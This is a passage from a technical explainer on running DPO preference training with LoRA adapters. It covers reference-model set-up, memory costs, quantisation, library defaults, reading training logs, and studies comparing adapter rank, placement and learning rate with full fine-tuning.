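Whether DPO stops too early depends on the goal, because the optimum of the KL-penalised objective can itself favour the rejected response. Suppose people split evenly on a pair for which the reference's gap is −3. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's gap is also −3, because evenly split labels don't move the policy away from the reference. The corrected loss uses a reference gap of zero for labels that disagree with the reference and the full gap of 3 for labels that agree, so its minimum is at −1.5. A reference with a gap of −1.5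 would give the DPO loss the same minimum, but only for an even split. As the share of people who disagree with the original reference grows from almost none to almost all, the gap needed in the substitute reference rises from about −3 to about 0. No single reference model can match the corrected loss at every level of preference, so the correction gives up the exact link to RLHF. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference is right, their loss trains harder on the mistake than DPO does.

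## One frozen model as policy and reference: how the adapter set-up works

The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so this copy takes up additional memory. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a program can run the model with the added matrices to get the policy and without them to get the reference.

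### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices that multiply a vector of inputs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, hypothesised that the change such a matrix needs for a new task has a low rank, meaning that it acts in only a few independent directions. They freeze the original matrix $W$, which has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and add the product of two thin matrices. The output for an input vector $x$ becomes

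$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Here $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank $r$ is typically between 8 and 64. The adapter has $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers, compared with $dk$ in the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

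Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model's output is the same with the adapter as without it. Suppose $W$ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, $A = (0.5, -0.5)$, $x = (3, 1)$ and $\alpha/r = 2$. Then $Ax = 1$, and with $B = (0, 0)$ the output is $(3, 1)$, the same as $Wx$. If an update changes $B$ to $(0.1, 0)$, the output becomes $(3.2, 1)$.

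Only one of the two matrices can start at zero. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, the gradients for the adapter are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^\top g\, x^\top$$

Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero at the first step, and only $B$ changes. From the second step on, both matrices change. If both started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never learn.

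The factor $\alpha/r$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. Hu and colleagues introduced it to reduce the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. They found that with the Adam optimiser, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the TRL library's command-line scripts use a rank of 16 and an $\alpha$ of 32 by default, so the factor is 2.

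Some newer adapters initialize their matrices differently, which can affect the DPO reference model. PiSSA builds its starting matrices from the main components of $W$ and subtracts their product from the frozen weights, so that the sum is unchanged. Switching off a PiSSA adapter therefore leaves a model without its main components, which is useless as a reference. Hugging Face also describes MiCA, which builds $B$ from the least important components, sets $A$ to zero and, like ordinary LoRA, leaves the frozen weights intact.

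### One training step

For a batch of preference pairs, a DPO step with a new adapter runs as follows:

1. With the adapter on, the program runs each prompt with its chosen response and again with its rejected response. It adds up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt, and keeps the intermediate results that it will need for the gradient.
2. With the adapter off, it runs the same text again and adds up the reference's log-probabilities. It computes no gradient for this pass, so it can discard the intermediate results at once.
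3. It subtracts to get the two log-ratios and the margin, and computes the loss.
4. It works backwards through the first pass to find the gradient for $A$ and $B$ in each layer, and the optimiser updates them.

The *disable_adapter* function in PyTorch's torchtune library marks every adapter in the model's modules as disabled, runs the requested computation and then removes the marks. PyTorch gives DPO as the example of its use.

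In the last step, the gradient still has to pass through the frozen matrices, because adapters in early layers affect the loss only through the layers above them. The program skips only the gradient for the frozen weights. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes 2 operations per weight and token, passing the gradient back through the layers takes 2 more, and computing gradients for the weights takes another 2. One DPO step then takes about 8 operations per weight and token with full fine-tuning (6 for the policy and 2 for the reference) and about 6 with LoRA. In ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3, which has no reference pass, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning.

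### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

The memory saving is much larger than the saving in computation. The figures below assume a common form of mixed-precision training, in which each fully trained weight needs 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight in 16-bit precision, used in the forward and backward passes
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit master copy, which the optimiser updates
- 2 bytes for the gradient
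- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages, in 32-bit precision

Frozen weights need only 2 bytes each. The adapter is small enough to keep in 32-bit precision, where each parameter takes 4 bytes for the weight, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the optimizer's averages.

The adapter's size depends on the model's shape. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with four large matrices in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. A rank-16 adapter on all seven has 1.31 million parameters per layer and 41.9 million in total, about 0.5% of the model. The table gives the memory in gigabytes, with the model rounded to 8 billion weights.

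| Set-up | Frozen weights | Trained weights | Gradients | Adam's averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, separate reference | 16 | 48 | 16 | 64 | 144 |
| LoRA, separate reference | 32 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 32.7 |
| LoRA, shared frozen weights | 16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 16.7 |
| LoRA, shared 4-bit frozen weights | 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 4.7 |

Most of the memory saving comes from not storing gradients and optimiser states for the frozen weights. Sharing those weights between policy and reference then halves what remains. The 4-bit figure is a lower bound, because quantised weights also need scaling constants and libraries usually leave the token embeddings in 16 bits. For Llama 3 8B, the actual figure is nearer 6 GB.

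The totals leave out the intermediate results of the forward pass, which LoRA does little to reduce. At every position, Llama 3 computes a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. For a pair of 1,024-token sequences, these scores alone take up 1.05 GB in 32-bit precision. With TRL's default batch of eight pairs per GPU, they would take up 8.4 GB if every sequence were that long.

Another TRL default can cancel out the memory saved by sharing one model. Hugging Face notes that when a user gives the DPO trainer a model's name without specifying a precision, it loads the weights in 32 bits. The frozen weights then take up 32 GB, as much as two 16-bit copies.

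### Precomputing the reference's log-probabilities

The reference model doesn't change during ordinary DPO, so its log-probabilities for a fixed dataset stay the same. A program can compute them once, before training, and store two numbers per pair. For 64,000 pairs at 4 bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte. TRL has an option to do this, which is off by default.

With full fine-tuning, precomputing the reference values removes the separate reference model from memory, which lowers the total in the example from 144 to 128 GB. With a shared base, it saves hardly any memory, but it reduces computation if training runs for more than one epoch. TRL trains for three epochs by default and recomputes intermediate results during the backward pass to save memory, which raises a LoRA step from 6 to 8 operations per weight and token. Three epochs then take 24 operations per weight and token,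 or 20 with stored reference values, because the reference runs once instead of three times.

The stored log-probabilities are valid only for the exact text that produced them. If a developer later changes the chat template or the maximum length, the policy and the reference will score different tokens, and the log-ratios will be wrong. Precomputing also rules out a reference that follows the policy during training. TRL doesn't support that kind of reference with a shared base either, because there is no separate reference model to update.

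### A 4-bit base

QLoRA combines LoRA with quantisation, which rounds each frozen weight to one of 16 values so that it fits into 4 bits. The adapter stays in higher precision. For each multiplication, the program converts the rounded weights back to 16 bits.

If rounding changes $W$ to $W + E$, the policy uses $W + E + (\alpha/r)BA$ and the reference uses $W + E$. Both contain the same error, so they are identical at the start of training, and the log-ratios measure only the adapter's effect. But the reference is now the quantised model, so if rounding has made it somewhat worse than the original, DPO regularises the policy towards the worse model.

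If the policy and reference use different precisions, their rounding errors no longer cancel. Suppose a 4-bit policy has a separate 16-bit reference, and rounding lowers the policy's average log-probability by 0.02 per token. A chosen response of 300 tokens then starts with a log-ratio of −6 and a rejected response of 200 tokens with −4. The margin is −2 before any training, solely because of rounding and the difference in length. A separate 8-bit reference, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* offers as a way to save memory, can cause the same problem in the opposite direction. For LoRA runs, sharing one quantised base avoids this offset and uses less memory.

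### When SFT was itself an adapter

The shared set-up assumes that the frozen weights are the intended reference. This assumption fails in the common case where a developer runs SFT with LoRA and then continues training the same adapter with DPO. The frozen weights are still those of the original model, so switching the adapter off removes SFT as well as DPO, and the reference is the model from before SFT. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, which covers the library that supplies TRL's adapters, describes switching the adapter off as a way to run the base model.

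Take a pair to which the SFT model gives log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one. The original model, which has never learned the chat format, gives them −60 and −50. With β = 0.1, the start of training looks like this:

| Quantity at step 0 | SFT model as reference | Original model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | 20 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | 12 |
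| Margin | 0 | 8 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| Gradient weight | 0.50 | 0.31 |

If the reference is the original model rather than the SFT model, the DPO loss includes any change SFT made to the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Pairs whose gap SFT increased therefore start with less weight in the gradient, and pairs whose gap it reduced start with more. The optimal policy is also a reweighted version of the original model, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the SFT model.

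A run with this mistake may still look normal. At β = 0.01, the gradient weight in the example would be 0.48, close to the correct 0.50. The earlier experiments with unusual references suggest that the harm will vary from model to model, since some of those references improved the result and others ruined it. A developer can deliberately choose the original model as the reference, but one who uses it by accident may interpret β and the logged rewards as if they measured distance from the SFT model.

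Adding a new adapter on top of the old one doesn't solve the problem if the program switches off all adapters together. An older edition of the DPO trainer's documentation, for version 0.7.10 of TRL, lists three remedies that do. Hugging Face describes loading two complete models, each with the SFT adapter, as workable but very inefficient. The developer can instead merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and put a new adapter on top, or load the SFT adapter twice, once to train and once as a frozen reference. Precomputing offers a further way out, provided that the program computes the stored values with the SFT adapter switched on. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the remedies compare as follows:

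| Remedy | Extra memory with a 16-bit base | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete models | about 16 GB | Cost |
| Merge, then add a new adapter | none | Rounding errors, especially with quantised weights |
| Second, frozen copy of the SFT adapter | about 0.17 GB | Needs support from the library |
| Log-probabilities stored from the SFT model | almost none | Works only with a fixed dataset |

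Merging means computing $W + (\alpha/r)BA$ once and storing the result as the new frozen matrix. In 16-bit precision the rounding error is small, and merging is the simplest choice. The final model consists of the merged weights and the DPO adapter. Loading that adapter onto the original base instead applies DPO's changes without those of SFT.

When a second copy of the adapter serves as the reference, the program has to switch between the two by name. Loading an adapter into a PEFT model doesn't activate it, so a program that loads the reference copy but never selects it will keep using the policy adapter.

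### The cost of merging into quantised weights

QLoRA trains the adapter on the rounded weights, $W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. Adding the adapter to the unrounded $W$ gives a combination that was never trained, and the adapter may still partly correct for an error that is no longer there. Hugging Face reports that this kind of merge lowers performance by 1–2% and leads to more empty responses, but names no benchmark for either.

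Crediting the researcher Tim Dettmers, it recommends quantising the base first, then merging the adapter into those rounded values and converting the result to 16 bits. This reproduces the weights the adapter was trained with, but the merged model now takes up 16 GB in the example. To run DPO with QLoRA, the developer has to quantise it again, which introduces a new error.

This second rounding can undo what the model learned in SFT, because an adapter's changes are often smaller than the gaps between the 16 permitted values. Suppose the values are evenly spaced between −0.1 and 0.1, about 0.013 apart. (Real 4-bit formats space them unevenly.) If the adapter has raised each weight by 0.002, less than half a gap, and the second rounding uses the same 16 values, every weight returns to its value before the merge, erasing the effect of SFT. A frozen second copy of the adapter avoids both errors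 and uses very little memory, so it is the better remedy when the base is quantised and the library supports it.

### What the libraries do by default

According to Hugging Face's current documentation, if the user supplies no reference model, the DPO trainer uses "the model state before DPO training starts". For a continued SFT adapter, that is the SFT model, which is the correct reference. Version 0.7.10 unloaded the adapter instead. The current page doesn't explain how the trainer preserves an adapter's starting state, so a check at the first step is still worthwhile.

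The old recipe for loading an adapter twice relied on a setting that named the reference adapter. TRL 0.29 removed this setting. In *bump trl to 0.29*, hjh0119 (2026) proposed restoring it in ms-swift, another training library, so that existing configurations would keep working.

TRL's behaviour has also changed for users who pass it a model that already has an adapter, along with the configuration for a new one. The older shared code silently merged the existing adapter first, as qgallouedec (2025) showed in *Clean up model preparation* while simplifying that code for TRL's other main trainers. By May 2026 the combination could raise an error, which ved1beta (2026) had to work around for SimPO training in the fine-tuning tool Axolotl, in *FIX:ValueError:You passed a PeftModel instance with peft_config*. Merging the existing adapter explicitly before creating the trainer avoids depending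 on either behaviour.

Other tools mostly assume a fresh adapter on a finished model. With the change *feat: enable trl's autounwrap*, Axolotl stopped passing a reference model to TRL when training an adapter and added a setting for users who want a separate one. Tunix's *DPO Demo with math (gsm8k)* uses the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B as the reference and builds the LoRA model on top of it. The example in Unsloth's *preference dpo orpo and kto* adds a rank-64 adapter to a complete 4-bit SFT model. In these two examples, SFT is already part of the frozen weights, so switching the adapter off gives the right reference. This is no longer guaranteed if a reader copies the code but substitutes an SFT adapter for the finished model.

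TRL's DPO trainer has a default learning rate of $10^{-6}$, but Hugging Face recommends about $10^{-5}$ for adapters on the same page, so an adapter trained at the default may hardly change. A LoRA configuration with no arguments also has fewer trainable parameters than the command-line default. In qgallouedec's test on Qwen3-0.6B, it had 1.1 million trainable parameters out of 597.2 million, which matches a rank of 8 on two of the attention matrices in each layer.

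### Checking the first step

If the policy and the reference are identical, the loss for every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whatever the value of β, and both implicit rewards are zero. Tiny deviations are normal, because 16-bit arithmetic can give slightly different results for batches of different shapes.

The rewards are a more sensitive test than the loss. If a wrong reference gives half the pairs a margin of 2 and the other half −2, the losses at β = 0.1 are 0.598 and 0.798. Their average, 0.698, is easy to mistake for the right value. But SFT usually raises the probability of both responses, so with the original model as reference, the average chosen reward would probably be well above zero. The chosen reward in the worked pair is 2.0.

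Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, can spoil the test by making two passes through the same model differ. TRL turns it off for both policy and reference by default. Dropout inside a new LoRA adapter can't affect the first step, since $B$ is zero and the adapter contributes nothing. In a continued SFT adapter, $B$ is no longer zero, so dropout can affect that step.

By default, TRL logs the loss every ten steps, so the first logged value is an average over a period in which the weights have already changed. To see the loss before the weights change, users can turn on logging of the first step or run an evaluation before training begins.

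A loss of 0.693 shows only that the policy and the reference match. If the program failed to load the SFT adapter, both would be the original model and the test would still pass. Comparing a few of the reference's log-probabilities with those from a separate run of the SFT model would reveal the error. The expected value of 0.693 applies only to the standard DPO loss with the starting model as reference. The IPO loss with $\tau = 0.1$, for example, starts at $(0-5)^2 = 25$.

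### Reading the training log

TRL records four quantities based on the implicit reward, each averaged over a batch or a logging interval. One of them, "margins", is β times the margin defined for the DPO loss.

| Logged quantity | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` | β times the log-ratio of the chosen response | Large changes in probability when β is small |
| `rewards/rejected` | β times the log-ratio of the rejected response | Whether the fall is specific to rejected responses |
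| `rewards/margins` | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | Both responses becoming less likely, or a few extreme pairs |
| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs with a higher chosen than rejected reward | The size of the difference, and the policy's own ranking |

For example, the pair with reference log-probabilities of −40 and −38 has a logged margin of 0.4 at β = 0.1 if the policy's values are −39 and −41. The margin and the loss are the same if the policy's values are −43 and −45. The chosen response has become 2.7 times more likely in the first case and 20 times less likely in the second. Only the separate rewards distinguish the two cases. They are 0.1 and −0.3 in the first, and −0.3 and −0.7 in the second. Hugging Face cautions that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely.

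The average margin can also rise while most pairs get worse. If nine pairs have a logged margin of −0.1 and one has 10, the average is 0.91 and the accuracy is 10%. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so 0.001 counts as much as 10. It also doesn't show which response the policy itself makes more probable.

At the first step, accuracy should be close to 0%, although many users would expect 50%. A pair counts as correct only if the chosen reward is strictly higher than the rejected one, and both rewards start at exactly zero. Rounding noise can raise the figure, so accuracy is a poor check on the set-up. Later in training, accuracy on pairs the model has already seen partly reflects memorisation, so accuracy on held-out pairs is the better measure.

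All four quantities depend on β and the reference, so they can't be used to compare runs that differ in either. A chosen reward of −0.3 means a log-ratio of −3 at β = 0.1 but −30 at β = 0.01. TRL also logs the policy's own log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. These don't depend on β or the reference, and they show directly whether the chosen responses are becoming less likely.

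## What changes when only low-rank adapters are trained

LoRA greatly reduces the memory DPO needs, but it also restricts how training can change each weight matrix. Few experiments have compared DPO with LoRA to DPO with full fine-tuning to measure the effect of this restriction. The two most direct comparisons use very small models and get conflicting results, and the learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement.

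### DPO with adapters and with all weights

*BA-DPO* has the more informative comparison. The team wanted to use LoRA on larger models, so it first tested the method on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct. Most responses in the training pairs ended with a person's name, and simulated annotators tended to favour female-coded and Black-coded names. The reference model chose each kind about half the time. DPO should raise both shares, so they are a sensitive measure of how far a run has moved the policy.

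The adapter had rank 32 and covered all linear layers. Every run lasted 1,000 steps at β = 0.1. A reward model scored the responses after the team removed the names.

| Training | Learning rate | Female-coded names | Black-coded names | Judge score | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | – | 0.498 | 0.517 | −3.30 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.964 | 0.992 | −2.75 | 0.037 |
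| LoRA, 10 times the rate | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.952 | 0.988 | −2.71 | 0.038 |
| LoRA, 40 times the rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.996 | 0.998 | −2.46 | 0.032 |

At ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, LoRA matched the full fine-tuning result on every measure, including the KL divergence. At forty times the rate, it had a stronger effect on the names than full fine-tuning did, and the paper's own bias correction worked less well. The KL divergence did not reveal this because it is averaged over about 210 tokens per answer, and the name takes up only a few. Raising the female share from 0.964 to 0.996 adds about 0.13 to the divergence of a whole answer, or 0.0006 per token. The drop in per-token divergence from 0.037 to 0.032 must therefore come from the rest of the text. The judge score did not get worse, so there was no sign of poorer writing.

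This check used one random seed, one rank and a single learning rate for full fine-tuning. It shows that an adapter can reproduce a particular full run, but not that the best LoRA run equals the best full run.

The higher learning rate also avoids a numerical problem. The team kept 32-bit master weights for full fine-tuning because 16-bit weights lose updates at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adam typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, less than 1/200 of that gap, so rounding would restore the old value every time. With LoRA, only the small adapter has to be in 32-bit precision.

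*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* favours full fine-tuning. The study trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen response and the incorrect label was the rejected one.

| Training | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO | Gain from DPO |
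|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 |

LoRA finished 1.6 points behind full fine-tuning, but it was already 2.2 points behind after SFT, so DPO narrowed the gap. LoRA also had unfavourable settings. In the paper's comparison of ranks, its SFT learning rate was only four times the rate for full fine-tuning. The paper gives a single DPO rate for all the later runs, which would mean LoRA's was no higher than full fine-tuning's. The DPO loss printed in the paper omits the reference model, and each response is only a label. The result is therefore weak evidence about DPO on ordinary text, although it does show how much a poorly chosen learning rate might hurt LoRA's results.

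### Rank under DPO

Studies that vary only the rank find little effect. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B scored 63.5% on school mathematics at rank 4, 64.4% at rank 16 and 63.8% at rank 64. The test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points and the differences could easily be noise.

Plaut ran the whole agent safety study at ranks 16 and 64. One measure was the share of a safety gain that survived later training for helpfulness:

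| β | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.90) | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86) |
| 0.1 | 0.84 (0.76 to 0.94) | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.02) |

The 95% intervals in brackets overlap, and the higher rank gave the larger value in only one of the two rows. The correlation between safety and helpfulness was also almost the same at both ranks.

Plaut did not have enough memory for full fine-tuning. To argue that the results would carry over to it, Plaut cites Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and colleagues, for the claim that rank 64 is nearly indistinguishable from full fine-tuning. That study used supervised and reinforcement learning, not DPO, so it remains an assumption that rank 64 comes as close to full fine-tuning in Plaut's setting.

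### Which layers to adapt

A developer can also put adapters in only some of the network's layers. Chen, Dong and Zhang tested this in *Hierarchical Alignment* (revised version, 2026), using DPO on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They put adapters on the attention matrices only. One set-up used rank-16 adapters in the middle third of the layers. Another spread the same number of trainable parameters over all layers, at rank 5 or 6. A third used rank 16 in all layers, with about three times as many parameters.

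At equal parameter count, the middle layers gave a lower loss on held-out pairs, by 0.0086 for Qwen and 0.0057 for Llama. Both 95% intervals exclude zero, though Llama's only just does. The total improvement was also small. A DPO run starts at a loss of 0.693, and the best block of layers reduced it only to 0.675 for Qwen and 0.656 for Llama. For Qwen, the advantage of the middle layers was therefore about half the best block's total reduction in loss. Adapters in Qwen's first nine layers barely reduced the loss, ending at 0.692. Because all these runs changed the policy so little, the ranking might change with longer training or a higher learning rate.

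The lower loss did not reliably produce better text. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the middle layers won minus the percentage they lost. For Llama's comparison with rank 16 everywhere, the result is for a nearby block that the team had selected by its loss.

| Comparison | Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the same parameters spread over all layers | DeepSeek-v4-pro | +8.1 | −7.6 |
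| Against rank 16 in all layers | DeepSeek-v4-pro | −4.3 (unclear) | −6.1 |
| Against rank 16 in all layers | GPT-5.5 | −2.9 (unclear) | −7.7 |
| Against rank 16 in all layers | People | −8.9 (unclear) | −6.9 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the 95% interval includes zero. On Llama, adapters in the middle layers gave the lower loss at equal parameter count, but the judge preferred text from the model with the higher loss. The human raters were the three researchers, who read Chinese translations without knowing which model had written each text. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a judge scored the middle-layer adapters 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale at equal parameter count, but their scores did not differ clearly from those of rank-16 adapters in every layer.

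The resource savings are better established. Adapting only the middle block of layers cut peak memory by about 18 GiB and time per step by 19%, compared with spreading the same number of parameters over all layers. This is probably because the backward pass can stop at the lowest adapted layer, so the program does not need to keep intermediate results from the layers below it. Chen and colleagues recommend starting with the middle layers when resources are short, then checking the generated text.

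### Evidence from supervised and reinforcement learning

In a much larger comparison outside DPO, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed it at first and then learned more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner at lower ranks. The researchers interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity.

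LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1 in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work in TRL, reports that the reward curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning also matched on a 3-billion-parameter model over 500 steps, with LoRA again at rank 1 and using ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The guide recommends rank 256 for SFT and ranks from 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, but gives no figure for DPO.

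The choice of matrices mattered more than the parameter count. On Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion parameters) clearly did better than attention adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion), and adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. Attention adapters also did worse with a small dataset and in reinforcement learning, where capacity should not have been a constraint. The feed-forward matrices hold most of a model's weights, so they contribute most to how a small training step changes the output. Chen and colleagues' placement results therefore come from the weaker kind of adapter. A DPO run with TRL's bare LoRA configuration would also use the weaker kind, because that configuration adapts only two attention matrices per layer.

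*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several other studies that found larger gaps. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B, both in instruction tuning and in continued pretraining. Rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. On more than 100 tasks with the smaller T5-base model, LoRA averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning. The results conflict partly because continued pretraining uses far more text than a small adapter can absorb, and probably also because of differences in tuning.

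### Learning rate, scaling and batch size

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. The researchers cannot adequately explain this number. Their theoretical estimate, the model's hidden size divided by $2\alpha$, gives 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$. The factor of ten agrees with the BA-DPO check, the best direct evidence that it also applies to DPO.

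The best rate hardly depended on the rank, for a reason that follows from the scaling factor. The adapter's contribution is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BA = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ is a row of $A$. The pieces $b_i a_i^\top$ all start from the same random distribution, so their expected first updates are equal. The right-hand side is $\alpha$ times the average of the pieces, so using more pieces doesn't change the expected size of the first update.

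This holds only if $\alpha$ stays fixed. Many developers instead set $\alpha$ to twice the rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments support this choice, because a fixed $\alpha$ may leave much of a high rank unused. But with this setting, going from rank 16 to rank 64 makes the expected first update four times as large, so a learning rate that suited rank 16 may be too high.

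For a given model and the usual random start for $A$, the product of $\alpha$ and the learning rate sets the size of the first updates. This gives a better comparison between the DPO studies than the learning rate alone:

| Study | Rank | $\alpha$ | Learning rate | Product | Pairs per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BA-DPO*, 7B and 8B models | 32 | 64 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.00032 | 32 |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | 32 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.00032 | 16 |
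| Plaut | 16 and 64 | 32 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0016 | 8 |

The first two studies start at the same speed, although they look different. Plaut's runs start five times faster, at a speed slightly above the 0.00128 of the BA-DPO run that overshot. The models and data differ, so Plaut's runs may not have overshot, but their starting speed makes them an uncertain guide to what full fine-tuning would have done.

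Short runs may need an even higher learning rate. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and the adapter learns faster as $B$ grows. Thinking Machines Lab suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under roughly 100 steps, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence. A DPO run on 3,000 pairs with 32 pairs per step has 94 steps per epoch, so small projects can fall into this range.

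Careful tuning also seems to matter more than the choice of LoRA variant. He et al. ran over 3,000 experiments and found that performance depended far more on the learning rate than on other settings. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the newer variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 1B, where the methods differed by at most 1.7 points in mathematics and 2.2 in coding across a wide range of ranks.

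Large batches were a weakness that a higher rank did not cure. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, while at a batch size of 32 the gap was small and shrank during training. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. He and colleagues' analysis shows how the two differ. If $G$ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for $W$, a small step of plain gradient descent on the adapter changes the combined matrix by approximately

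$$-\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\left(G A^\top A + B B^\top G\right)$$

In one gradient step, full fine-tuning would change a weight matrix by $-\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient with respect to that matrix. LoRA applies only the parts of $G$ that align with the current directions of its low-rank factors $A$ and $B$, and those directions take many steps to change. A larger batch gives fewer steps for the same data, which may be why larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning.

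Hugging Face recommends an effective batch size below 32. With TRL's default of eight pairs per GPU, a DPO run on eight GPUs has an effective batch size of 64. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes in these experiments, so a smaller batch doesn't reduce quality. None of these studies measured this effect for DPO, but the GPT-2 comparison used a batch size of 128, which may have added to LoRA's deficit.

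### How much information preference pairs contain

Thinking Machines Lab explains the success of rank 1 in reinforcement learning by how little information the training supplies. Each episode ends in a single reward, which provides about one bit if the answer is simply right or wrong. The lab's mathematics run had 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, far more than the run supplied.

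The same argument appears to apply to DPO. Given the two texts and the current policy, the label determines only which response the gradient pushes up and which of two weights applies. The gradient can therefore take only two values, so each label contributes at most one bit, and 60,000 pairs contribute at most 60,000 bits. If a random 30% of the labels are wrong, each label supplies only about 0.12 bits about the true preference, or roughly 7,000 bits in total.

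The argument has a gap, however. In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own responses, so their text gives it no new information about the task, but in ordinary DPO the responses often come from other models. The Olmo 3 team always chose the response from the larger of two models, so the labels were fully predictable from the source, and all the useful information was in the text. The amount is hard to measure, but the information needed to memorise every response is a generous upper limit. At 300 tokens per response and about 1 bit per token, a typical figure for language model training, 60,000 pairs contain 36 million bits. The table compares these counts with the storage of an adapter on all layers of Llama 3 8B.

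| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 60,000 labels, 30% of them wrong | about 7,000 |
| 60,000 labels, at most | 60,000 |
| Full text of both responses | 36 million |
| Storage at rank 1 | 5.2 million |
| Storage at rank 16 | 84 million |

Rank 1 has ample capacity for the labels but not the text, while rank 16 can hold both. DPO only requires learning what separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, not memorising them, so it should need far less capacity than 36 million bits. This fits the flat results between ranks 4 and 64. The original argument applies almost unchanged to online DPO, where the policy generates the responses. Picking the best and worst of four responses supplies up to $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits per prompt instead of one.

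The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on synthetic data and doesn't measure how quickly an adapter learns. Enough storage also doesn't guarantee that some low-rank change produces the desired behaviour. Spare capacity can also let an adapter fit noise, and a low rank doesn't prevent this, because even a rank-1 adapter could store all 60,000 labels many times over, including the wrong ones.

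### Why a low rank does not keep the policy near the reference

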